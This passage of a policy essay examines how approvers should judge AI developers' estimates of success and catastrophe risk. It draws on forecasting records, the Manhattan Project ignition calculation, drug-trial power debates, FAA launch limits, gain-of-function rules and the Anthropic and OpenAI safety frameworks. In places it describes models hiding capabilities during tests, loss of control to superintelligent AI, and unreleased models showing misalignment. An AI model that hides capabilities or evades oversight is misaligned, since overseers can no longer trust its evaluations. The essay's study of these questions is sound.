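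Forecasters have also been much too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. They could have answered "0 to 100" to be safe, but on one question about programming contests, so many gave narrow ranges in different places that at most half of them could be right, whatever the result.

### Why forecasting ability is easier than forecasting safety

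Company leaders have the best recent record of predicting AI progress, but this does not show that their risk estimates are reliable. Someone who is always optimistic about their own company's technology will look well informed whenever progress is fast. The same optimism would lead them to expect powerful models and to expect those models to be safe, and only the first expectation has been tested.

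Capability forecasts also get quick and frequent feedback, because developers test new models on the same benchmarks as old ones and anybody can compare the scores. Capability is also easier to demonstrate than the reliability of a safeguard, because a model that solves 94 out of 100 hard mathematics problems has shown impressive ability, while a safeguard that stops 94 out of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon still lets six through.

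Häggström gives two reasons to doubt that testing can close this gap. No finite set of tests can cover every situation that will arise after release, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after OpenAI released it. A capable model might also hide what it can do during a test. The developer can trust the results only if it already knows that the model is unable or unwilling to deceive it, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. He thinks developers should have to show before release that the risk is small, and that so far they have failed to do so.

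He puts it too strongly when he calls such tests "strictly speaking, useless". A test that finds a dangerous ability is good evidence that the ability exists, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

Underestimating a model's capability can also make a safety forecast wrong. A developer that expects a model to be mediocre at hacking will build safeguards to match. If the model scores 20 points higher than expected, as the best ones did on Cybench, those safeguards may be inadequate even if they work as planned.

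### Calculating the risk of ending the world

When there is no record to learn from, scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from theory. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Three of them compared the energy such a reaction would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", so that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely however hot the air became.

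The physicists did the calculations before the first nuclear test, in July 1945. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted on Physics Forums by undefined314, that the calculation had shown igniting the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible" and had settled the question. He was right, but the physicists who knew the argument best still wanted better evidence a year after the test. The last sentence of their surviving report, from August 1946, which Häggström quotes, says that the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work "highly desirable".

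They had good reason to be careful, because weapon designers could get the physics wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 American test Castle Bravo, whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing, but it fed the reaction. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and some of them died.

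A calculated risk should therefore include the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose that a calculation puts the risk of catastrophe at 3 in 100,000. There is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the real risk is 1%. The total is then

(0.99 × 0.00003) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.00013

or 13 in 100,000, which is more than four times the calculated figure. Most of the risk comes from the possible mistake, so checking the argument would do more good than refining the number.

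Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but that further research was needed. It released the model anyway. The parallel is imperfect because the physicists could work from known physical laws, while OpenAI had only tests.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) define the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI. The name comes from a story, which they call apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the 1945 atomic bomb test after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. Engels, Baek and colleagues would like AI developers to have a comparable estimate.

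They suggest estimating the constant from contests in which a weaker AI model tries to supervise a stronger one. For a gap in general ability that would normally let the weaker player win about 9% of the time, they estimated that supervision would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on which of their four games was played. The highest rate came from a debate game, where a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The researchers had told the models to play the villain, and they acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real supervision. The constant is a useful concept, but nobody can calculate it yet.

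### The spread of catastrophe estimates

Experts' estimates of the danger from AI vary much more than the estimates at NASA did, if we include people who think the danger is negligible. Engels and colleagues cite Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton as thinking that humans will probably lose control of superintelligent AI, Dario Amodei as putting the risk at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun as putting it close to zero. Aaronson's forecast of about 2% and Häggström's double-digit figure fall between the extremes.

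Even people who agree that the danger is serious disagree about its size. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, and half fell between 14% and 50%. The organisers had invited people who work on such risks, so the median is probably higher than it would be among AI researchers in general. The respondents also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was considerably more likely and not necessarily bad.

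An approver can't use one of these numbers for a single model, because they cover decades and the actions of every developer. Suppose AI had a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and this risk came in equal, independent parts from 500 releases. Each release would carry a risk of about 0.06%. Someone worried about humanity's future could then consistently approve a particular model under a 0.1% cap. But the risk would probably be very uneven, so a developer that cites the average has to show that its own model is typical.

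Wide disagreement about a risk is also a reason to doubt precise estimates of it. If well-informed people's estimates range from near zero to 95%, a developer that claims to know the risk to the nearest percentage point needs an unusually good explanation.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even honest and unbiased estimates can lead to too many approvals if several developers decide for themselves. Suppose five developers could each build the same system, and that one release by any of them would expose everyone to its dangers. The true chance of success is 70%, and all five have promised to go ahead only if they think it is at least 80%. Their estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. (On the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of the estimates fall within one standard deviation of the truth.)

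A developer goes ahead if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too high, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

Each developer would make the wrong decision only about one time in six, but more often than not at least one of them would release the system. With ten developers, the chance of a release rises to 82%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic party decides for everyone when any one of them can act alone.

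The result is very different if the median estimate decides. At least three of the five estimates then have to be too high by 10 points or more. Adding the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are gives

(10 × 0.16³ × 0.84²) + (5 × 0.16⁴ × 0.84) + 0.16⁵ = 3%

The developers could instead require unanimous agreement, but this would often block projects that should go ahead. If the true chance of success were 90%, all five would agree to proceed only 42% of the time, whereas they would approve the project 97% of the time if they used their median estimate. If the developers cannot share their estimates, each can use a stricter threshold. A threshold of about 88% would bring the chance that anyone releases the bad system back down to 16%.

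The curse also affects an approver who sees only the applications that developers choose to submit, because developers who looked at the same evidence and decided against the project don't apply. Among developers whose estimates pass the 80% threshold, the average estimate is about 85%, although the true chance is 70%.

These figures assume that the errors are independent, but AI developers use similar methods and tests, hire from one another and read the same research. The next table shows what happens when the errors are partly or wholly the same.

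| Correlation between errors | At least one proceeds | The median estimate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 1 (identical) | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because the most optimistic developer's estimate is no longer far from the others. They also make the median less useful, since consulting five developers who all make the same error is no better than consulting one.

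A bias that every developer shares is even worse. If all five developers were too optimistic by an average of 10 points, with independent errors on top, at least one would go ahead 97% of the time, and the median estimate would pass half the time. Pooling the estimates removes the errors that differ between developers but not the optimism they share, so the approver needs some evidence from outside the group.

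### Checks an approver can run

The easiest check is to ask the developer to write down the reasons behind its estimate. Suppose the developer of the medicine model explains its 1% risk as a 20% chance that somebody dangerous tries to use the model for a weapon, a 25% chance that the safeguards fail if they do, and a 20% chance that the person can then carry out the plan. An approver can ask a security expert about the safeguards and a biologist about the person's chance of carrying out the plan. If the safeguards have a 75% chance of failing instead of 25%, the total risk is 3%. The developer should also list the assumptions that would do the most damage if they were wrong, as the designers of Castle Bravo might have done with their lithium. Written reasons also help explain mistakes later. Epoch AI could look for the causes of the mistaken Cybench forecast because a few dozen forecasters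 had explained their answers.

The next test is to compare the estimate with similar cases, and the result depends on which cases are chosen. NASA's managers disregarded thousands of rocket flights because those rockets had no crew, and an AI developer could similarly find a reason to exclude each unwelcome case. The approver should therefore choose several sets of cases before seeing the developer's estimate, such as the developer's last ten projects, other companies' releases of similar models, and the early years of other dangerous technologies. The approver should also include near misses, since they are far more common than disasters. Before internal use begins, the developer could predict how many times the model will get past a safeguard in the first month. A few dozen such predictions would give the developer a Brier score, which would be some evidence of its judgement but could not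 prove that its estimate of catastrophe was right.

The approver should also get forecasts from people with nothing to gain, whether or not a formal external review follows. Independence alone does not make forecasts accurate, as the superforecasters' poor record on AI progress shows. Outside forecasters also need to see the developer's test results, and they should come from different fields so that they don't all share the same assumptions. They should write down their estimates before they see the developer's estimate or talk to each other. The median is a reasonable starting point, but the approver should also read the reasons given by whoever is furthest from it.

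Dissent inside the company may be even more valuable, since the engineers at Marshall knew much more about the shuttle's engines than most outsiders did. The approver could ask every senior member of the project for a private estimate and publish the spread without names. It could also require the developer to pay a separate team to try to prove the system unsafe. Feynman found that NASA had an independent group that tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would. He thought the software checks were of the highest quality, even though NASA had fooled itself about the booster rockets.

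Finally, the approver should ask for a range instead of a single figure, and assume that the range is too narrow. Suppose the developer says that its best guess for the risk of catastrophe is 1%, but under questioning admits that 0.1%, 1% and 10% all seem equally plausible. The risk to use in the calculation is the average:

(0.1% + 1% + 10%) / 3 = 3.7%

The high figure contributes nearly all of this. A developer that is unsure about a small risk therefore faces a larger risk than its best guess. Under a 1% cap, the medicine model would have to wait until its developer could rule out the 10%.

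## Comparing how medicine, spaceflight and hazardous biology use success

None of the main US rules for drug trials, rocket launches and experiments on dangerous viruses requires a minimum chance of success before the work starts. The rules rely on other protections, which vary with who is at risk and how a failure could harm them.

### Two approvals for one drug

A drug company needs permission to test a drug on people and, years later, to sell it. Before a trial in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the laboratory and animal data and can stop the trial if the risk to participants is unreasonable. An ethics committee must also find the risks reasonable compared with any benefit to the participants and the knowledge the trial should produce. Neither body has to conclude that the drug will probably work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach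 the market, so a 50% success threshold at this stage would end most drug development.

Low odds of success are tolerable in an early drug trial because it may involve only a few dozen volunteers, whom doctors watch closely. More people take the drug as the evidence for it improves.

Permission to sell a drug is much harder to get. The company must provide substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works, and the FDA must judge that its benefits outweigh its risks. By then the company's forecast hardly matters, because the FDA can look at results instead. This is an advantage because investigators are bad at predicting the results of their own trials.

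### The dispute over underpowered trials

Before a trial begins, ethics committees often look at its statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* (2024) gives the usual minimum as 80%, for a test in which a useless treatment would appear to have an effect only 5% of the time.

Power is the chance that a trial detects a benefit if the treatment works, not the chance that the treatment works. If a drug has a 30% chance of working and its trial has 80% power, the chance that the trial detects a real benefit is 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%. The 80% convention therefore sets a threshold for how likely the trial is to answer its question, and a trial can meet it even if the drug will probably fail.

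Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin (2002), in *The continuing unethical conduct of underpowered clinical trials*, argued that trials with too little statistical power are usually unethical. People who join a trial accept risk and inconvenience, often because they want to help others, and a trial that probably can't answer its question gives little in return. Defenders of small trials had replied that researchers could combine the results with those of similar trials, a method called meta-analysis, but Halpern and colleagues thought this excused few of them. They accepted small trials of rare diseases if researchers planned in advance to combine the results. According to The Gray Sheet's *“Underpowered” Trials Unethical Unless In Early Phase Or Meta-Study* (2002), they also accepted early trials designed to guide later, decisive ones.

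Bacchetti, Wolf and colleagues (2005) replied in *Ethics and Sample Size* that a larger trial also burdens more people, and that its power grows more slowly than the number of participants. The table applies their formula to a treatment whose effect is a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients normally differ).

| Participants | Power | Power per 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
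| 100 | 24% | 24 points |
| 250 | 51% | 20 points |
| 500 | 80% | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 98% | 10 points |

If a trial's value is proportional to its power, the smallest trial here gives the most value for the burden on each participant. Bacchetti and colleagues give an example in which taking part is so burdensome that only trials of up to about 260 people are justified. A trial of that size has 53% power, and one large enough to reach 80% would be unethical because it would put too many people through that burden. Bacchetti later used the term "threshold myth" for the belief that studies with less than 80% power cannot be worthwhile (*Current sample size conventions*, 2010).

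This is a strong argument against a fixed 80% threshold, but it depends on how much proof a trial needs. If the standard allows a useless treatment to appear to have an effect only 1% of the time instead of 5%, the same formula gives the best value per participant at a power of just over 50%, among trials with at least 10% power. Under the much stricter standard that particle physicists use to announce a discovery, the best value comes at about 80%. The case against small studies that will probably fall short of the required evidence therefore gets stronger as that requirement rises.

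Researchers can also meet the threshold without improving the trial, because a trial has more power to detect a larger effect. In a dialogue in *Enhancing Team Science by Training Collaborative Biostatisticians* (2025), a statistician refuses to pretend that a difference between 40% and 15% is the smallest that would matter to patients. With 50 people in each group, a trial has roughly 80% power to detect that difference, but only about 45% power to detect a difference between 30% and 15%. An AI developer can likewise raise its chance of success by choosing an easier goal.

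The two sides disagree about statistical power much as just war theorists disagree about success. Halpern and colleagues treat adequate power as a moral constraint with a few exceptions. Bacchetti and colleagues ask only whether the study's value outweighs the burden on participants, much as Hurka reduces the success condition to proportionality. On this view, low power can still be a prudential objection. For example, a funder might reject a small trial because it would cost too much per participant, without accusing anyone of acting unethically.

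Bacchetti and colleagues make the stronger case about the threshold, but they are less convincing about what to tell volunteers. Halpern and colleagues wanted researchers to warn volunteers that a small trial might produce little public benefit. Bacchetti and colleagues answered that large trials would need warnings too, since even a trial with 95% power can miss a real effect. But someone who volunteers to help future patients could reasonably care whether the chance of missing the effect is 5% or 75%.

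### Licences to launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches in the United States. FAA (2026) announced in March that all licensing would now take place under one set of rules, known as Part 450. The main limits, in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the government's online text as of August 2026, are:

- The expected number of casualties among the general public must not exceed 1 × 10⁻⁴ per launch, or one casualty in 10,000 launches.
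- No member of the public may face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty.

People working at neighbouring sites may face more risk, and separate limits protect aircraft.

Expected casualties depend on both the chance of failure and the harm a failure would do. Suppose a new rocket has a 50% chance of failing, but it flies over the ocean, where a failure would cause only 0.0001 casualties on average. A second rocket has a 1% chance of failing, but it flies over a city, where a failure would cause 0.1 casualties on average.

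| Rocket | Expected casualties | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| New rocket over the ocean | 0.50 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 | Half |
| Reliable rocket over a city | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | Ten times |

The new rocket meets the limit and the reliable one doesn't, so these safety criteria do not require a mission to be likely to succeed. If a rocket falls harmlessly into the sea, the operator, its customers and their insurers bear the loss. A 2026 FAA proposal lists the interests that launch licensing protects as public health and safety, property, national security and foreign policy, and does not include the operator's profits.

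A kind of success condition does apply after launch. Operators often protect the public by deliberately ending a flight, usually by destroying the rocket. An operator that relies on this method must set limits that prevent a rocket from flying on and increasing the danger to the public once it cannot achieve a "useful mission". The same principle would suit AI training. A developer might accept some risk while a training run could still reach its goal, but once it cannot, continuing to run a dangerous system puts people at risk for no benefit.

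The rules also limit how bad a failure can be. An operator can meet this requirement by being able to end the flight safely, or by showing the FAA that the vehicle is reliable enough. Otherwise, the expected casualties from any reasonably foreseeable failure must be no more than one in 1,000, assuming the failure occurs, however unlikely it is.

Under the launch limit, expected public casualties stay low even over many launches. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in the 2025 fiscal year and expects up to 4,288 over the next ten years. If every one of those 4,288 operations carried the maximum permitted risk of 0.0001 expected public casualties, the total for the decade would be about 0.4.

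### Experiments on enhanced pathogens

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter viruses in ways that could make them more infectious or deadly. They hope to help prevent pandemics by learning how viruses might evolve and preparing vaccines and treatments, but an accident could start a pandemic.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work. The U.S. government's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) set out eight principles that agencies could adopt to lift the pause, although it did not bind them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turned these into criteria for its own funding in HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). Three of them correspond closely to conditions for a just war:

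- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question.

Assessing scientific soundness partly involves judging whether the experiment can work, though HHS attached no probability to it. The other two criteria are proportionality and necessity. A project had to meet all eight criteria, so great benefits could not make up for a badly designed experiment or for ignoring a safer alternative. This requirement resembles Uniacke's advice to keep morally distinct questions separate.

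According to *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, reviewers of two projects in 2018 found no safer method that would work equally well. They accepted both, with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. HHS partly accepted a third project in 2019, and the money later went to approaches that did not involve enhanced pathogens. That outcome suggests why an approver should ask about alternatives even when a project's benefits look large enough.

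A broader policy, published in 2024, never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, as saying there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

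The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for an experiment if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A high chance of success does not exempt an experiment, because the result the scientists want may be what endangers the public.

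The policy has different rules for research that only might produce such an outcome. Agencies can fund it after a new independent body has checked that it falls outside the ban. The scientists and their institution must first compare the risks with the benefits and plan changes to the experiment to keep it outside the ban. But the policy drops the explicit requirement that no safer method exist. This is a loss, because a project can stay outside the ban and still be more dangerous than it needs to be.

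Critics think the ban goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology as saying the policy will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear that vague wording will cause confusion.

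The wording leaves a lot to judgement. According to a footnote to the definition of banned research, readers should weigh the possible medical benefits against the possible harm to society. Someone therefore still has to judge proportionality before deciding whether the ban applies, although a ban is supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

The ban also has large gaps. It covers federal funding, while a working group considers what to do about privately funded research. It generally allows scientists to design a dangerous pathogen on a computer, as long as they don't then make it with federal money. So the developer of the medicine model could train it without breaking this policy, even if the model could design such pathogens.

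*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, kept projects on hold after the policy appeared, until the review body existed and agencies had published their guidance. The deadlines for these steps were 18 October and 17 November.

### What the differences mean for AI

The table sets the approvals side by side.

| Approval | Who estimates success, and when | Does a low estimate block approval? | Who bears the risk |
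|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a drug trial | Investigators, before anyone takes the drug | No, though a committee may object to low power | Volunteers |
| Selling a drug | The FDA, from trial results | Yes, if the evidence of benefit is too weak | Patients |
| Launching a rocket | The operator estimates the chance of failure before the flight | Only if failure would endanger the public too much | People near the site or under the route |
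| Enhancing a pathogen | Scientists and reviewers, before funding | No fixed minimum, and since 2026 a ban on the most dangerous work | Potentially everyone |

Consent explains much of the pattern. A trial volunteer can accept a small chance of benefit for herself or for science, but people under a rocket's route have not agreed to any risk, so launch rules limit each person's risk to one in a million. AI projects involve both people who have consented and people who haven't. A developer can pay informed testers to try an unreliable model on isolated computers, and a low chance of success is no reason to stop them. If the model could harm people outside the test, the testers' consent is no longer enough.

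Doctors can stop a trial and regulators can withdraw a drug, although neither can undo an injury. Nobody can recall a virus that is spreading. Whether an AI model can be withdrawn depends on how the developer releases it. The developer can switch off the medicine model if it runs only on the developer's own computers, but if people can download it, copies will remain in use whatever the approver later decides. An approver could therefore treat a release on the developer's computers like an early drug trial, starting with a few users and adding more as evidence accumulates. A downloadable model needs something closer to the caution that governments apply to pathogens, because evidence gathered after release may come too late to help.

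The FAA's launch rules are of limited use to someone approving an AI model that could kill everyone. A model with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people would just meet the limit for each individual, but its 8,000 expected deaths would be 80 million times the limit for the public as a whole. To meet the public limit, the chance of killing everyone would have to be below about one in 80 trillion, and no test could establish this. The FAA can use both limits because a rocket endangers relatively few people at a time.

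The argument for small, underpowered studies is also weaker for AI projects. Bacchetti and colleagues assume that a smaller trial burdens fewer people, but an AI project with a poor chance of success can endanger as many people as a promising one. If two releases each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, and one has an 80% chance of success while the other has a 20% chance, the second offers a quarter of the expected benefit for the same risk. Halpern and colleagues' objection to underpowered trials is therefore stronger for dangerous AI releases than for medicine. A developer could answer it by also reducing the danger, for example by giving the medicine model only to a few laboratories that the approver has checked.

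Finally, rockets and drugs have long track records. The launch rules require an operator's risk analysis to be at least as cautious as the results of "previous mishaps, tests, or other valid benchmarks". Under that rule, NASA's managers could not have defended their estimate of one shuttle loss in 100,000 flights. AI developers have no such record for the worst catastrophes, so a precise limit on the probability of these catastrophes may give false reassurance.

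An approver can still use the launch rule of assuming the failure has already happened. For the medicine model, the approver would ask how far someone could get towards a biological weapon if every safeguard for refusing dangerous requests stopped working. If they could get most of the way, the developer should remove the dangerous knowledge from the model before release, even if it thinks the safeguards will almost certainly work.

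## Deciding who approves, and what AI rules now require

Even with good estimates of success and risk, someone has to decide whether a project goes ahead. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can say no, but Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives a new OpenAI model might endanger.

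### Why everyone cannot have a veto

A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent to operate. If the same rule applied to risks imposed on everyone, any one person could stop a project. Even if only one person in a million objected to the medicine model, about 8,000 people could veto it.

Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who has examined what happens when people apply informed consent outside medicine. If everyone has a veto, large projects that affect many people become impossible. But Hansson thinks it is wrong to call a weaker standard "informed consent", because a weaker standard "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström adds that universal vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that made the world richer.

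Häggström thinks AI companies need democratic consent, which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject. He sees neither at present. He also argues that even successful AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. If so, a high chance of success cannot replace consent, because some people may object to the success itself. Many people might object to a system that its developer hopes will do most human jobs, though hardly anyone objects to better medicines.

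Elections are a clumsy way to approve a particular model, since voters choose between parties on dozens of issues. It would be more practical for a legislature to set the risk cap and say which benefits count, after a public debate, and for a regulator to apply those rules to each project. People would then be consenting to the system rather than to every decision made under it. Hansson's wider work on risk suggests that such a system should share risks and benefits fairly and work to the advantage of each person it exposes to danger. Road traffic roughly meets this standard, because most people whom drivers endanger also benefit from roads. A dangerous model for developing medicines would not meet it if only rich people could afford the medicines.

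A national legislature also represents only some of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and the European Union between 5% and 6%, so if both approved a model that could endanger everyone, about nine in ten of the people at risk would have had no vote. No international body has the power to license AI models. Until one does, a national approver can at least weigh harm to foreigners and harm to its own citizens equally.

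### Saunders's principles for high-risk decisions

William Saunders offers more detailed advice in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned because he had lost confidence in how its leaders made decisions.

Saunders's first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress, and he thinks Congress should have known about it if there was any serious doubt that Congress would approve. When a decision endangers the whole world, he would also like to involve other countries and the public. At the very least, some of the people deciding should have no conflict of interest. He applies this even to safety staff, because people who have worked hard to make something safe struggle to think critically about how it might fail.

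Developers can object that they can't consult the public about a secret model without helping their rivals. Saunders answers that people can discuss hypothetical cases in advance. A legislature could decide how much risk it would accept from a model that designs medicines, even if it didn't know whether any company had built one.

His second principle forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits worth 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but benefits ten times the costs might be, if the people calculating them were confident that they had not made a tenfold error.

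With the values used earlier, the medicine model has an expected benefit of 80 points and an expected harm of 10. The benefit is only eight times the harm, so the model narrowly fails even if we ignore the project's cost.

| Chance of success | Expected benefit | Highest risk with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 points | 0.8% |
| 20% | 20 points | 0.2% |

Saunders doesn't need a separate success threshold, because a project that is less likely to succeed must also be safer to be approved. The figure of ten is a rough judgement, but a project with that margin would still roughly break even if its developer had underestimated the risk as badly as the early Soviet rocket engineers did.

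Saunders also ranks the evidence a developer might offer. A mathematical proof of safety would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. A theory precise enough to calculate the risk, as physicists had for the first nuclear test, ranks second. A safety case that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests, ranks below that, followed by extensive testing for danger that finds none. Arguments that no independent person has examined are near the bottom, just above "vibes". On this ranking, a developer's bare statement that it has an 80% chance of success is very weak evidence, though the test results behind it may be much stronger.

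### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Its main procedure is a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months:

1. Anthropic's experts describe the main threats, the evidence about its models, the safeguards and the risk that remains.
2. The company explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so why.
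3. Other staff look for weak arguments and missing evidence. Anthropic will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on any plans for development or release that follow from it.
5. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps to choose the board.

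The board and the trust normally hear about the decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors already pose, known as marginal risk. If Anthropic also considers the industry's overall risk high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

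This is a sensible check on an argument that companies can easily abuse. But two signatures would be enough if Anthropic instead justified a large risk by promising large benefits, which are just as easy to exaggerate.

At a minimum, the policy requires outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. A highly capable model is broadly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. In a summary table elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic plans outside review for models at that level without mentioning the condition about omissions. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to ask for a review of any report.

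The trust must also approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete report and have 30 days to publish their comments, including any disagreements. But Anthropic can decide without waiting for the comments, and the reviewers cannot block anything.

The report's timing further weakens it as a form of approval. Anthropic doesn't write a new report for each model, so it can release a model between reports. It must publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If only its staff use the model, Anthropic can publish the analysis up to 30 days after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. Employees may have been using the model for weeks by then.

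A success estimate would fit naturally into the second step, where Anthropic already has to compare benefits with risks, because the value of a benefit depends on how likely it is. But the policy does not require the company to give that probability, name measurable benefits or say who will receive them. For the medicine model, the report could include the chance that at least two new medicines would enter human trials by 2030. Later reports could record whether they did, just as the policy already requires Anthropic to report the safety goals it misses.

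Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's policy is voluntary and the company can change it, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. The same two executives who sign the reports propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

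### How OpenAI decides

Between stages, OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The company relies on different things as the model gets closer to release.

| Stage | What OpenAI relies on or checks |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers and constant monitoring |
| Use by employees | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it if it doesn't, plus filters against misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons |
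| Public release | More safety tests, a review of the warnings from internal use and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence does not meet its standards. One of the company's reasons for strict controls on research is that researchers sometimes use models on a larger scale than the public does. For example, it used 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI has held back models that needed more time to meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

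OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can examine the decision at each stage, but under the *Preparedness Framework* the company's leaders can overrule it. Saunders objected to a similar arrangement when OpenAI was drafting the first version of the framework. A senior executive had asked whether people might want to release a model at the "Critical" level. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release "High" or "Critical" models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough.

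OpenAI's clearest test for accepting a risk is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI considers how severe and how likely a model's harm could be, takes its safeguards into account, and adds a margin for error. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. It does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level. When it accepts a remaining risk, it records why and what could make that judgement out of date.

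The test doesn't include benefits, so a useless model can pass as easily as one that cures cancer. The poor prospect in the earlier table, with a 3% chance of success and a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, would pass if OpenAI considered a 0.5% risk acceptable. OpenAI could fix this by adding the expected benefits, and the chance of achieving them, to its written justification. It would be best to start with the decision whether to continue a training run, which could follow the launch rule about flights that can no longer achieve a useful mission.

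OpenAI already sells a product similar to the medicine model. It offers Rosalind, a life sciences model, only to researchers it has vetted, and treats this restriction as one of its safeguards. An approver could ask for the same restriction instead of choosing between a full release and a ban.

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its work. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators of its models, safeguards and monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Access matters because an assessor who sees only what the company selects cannot form an independent estimate.

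### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest model it planned to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. The early evidence about Astra was one reason, and Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

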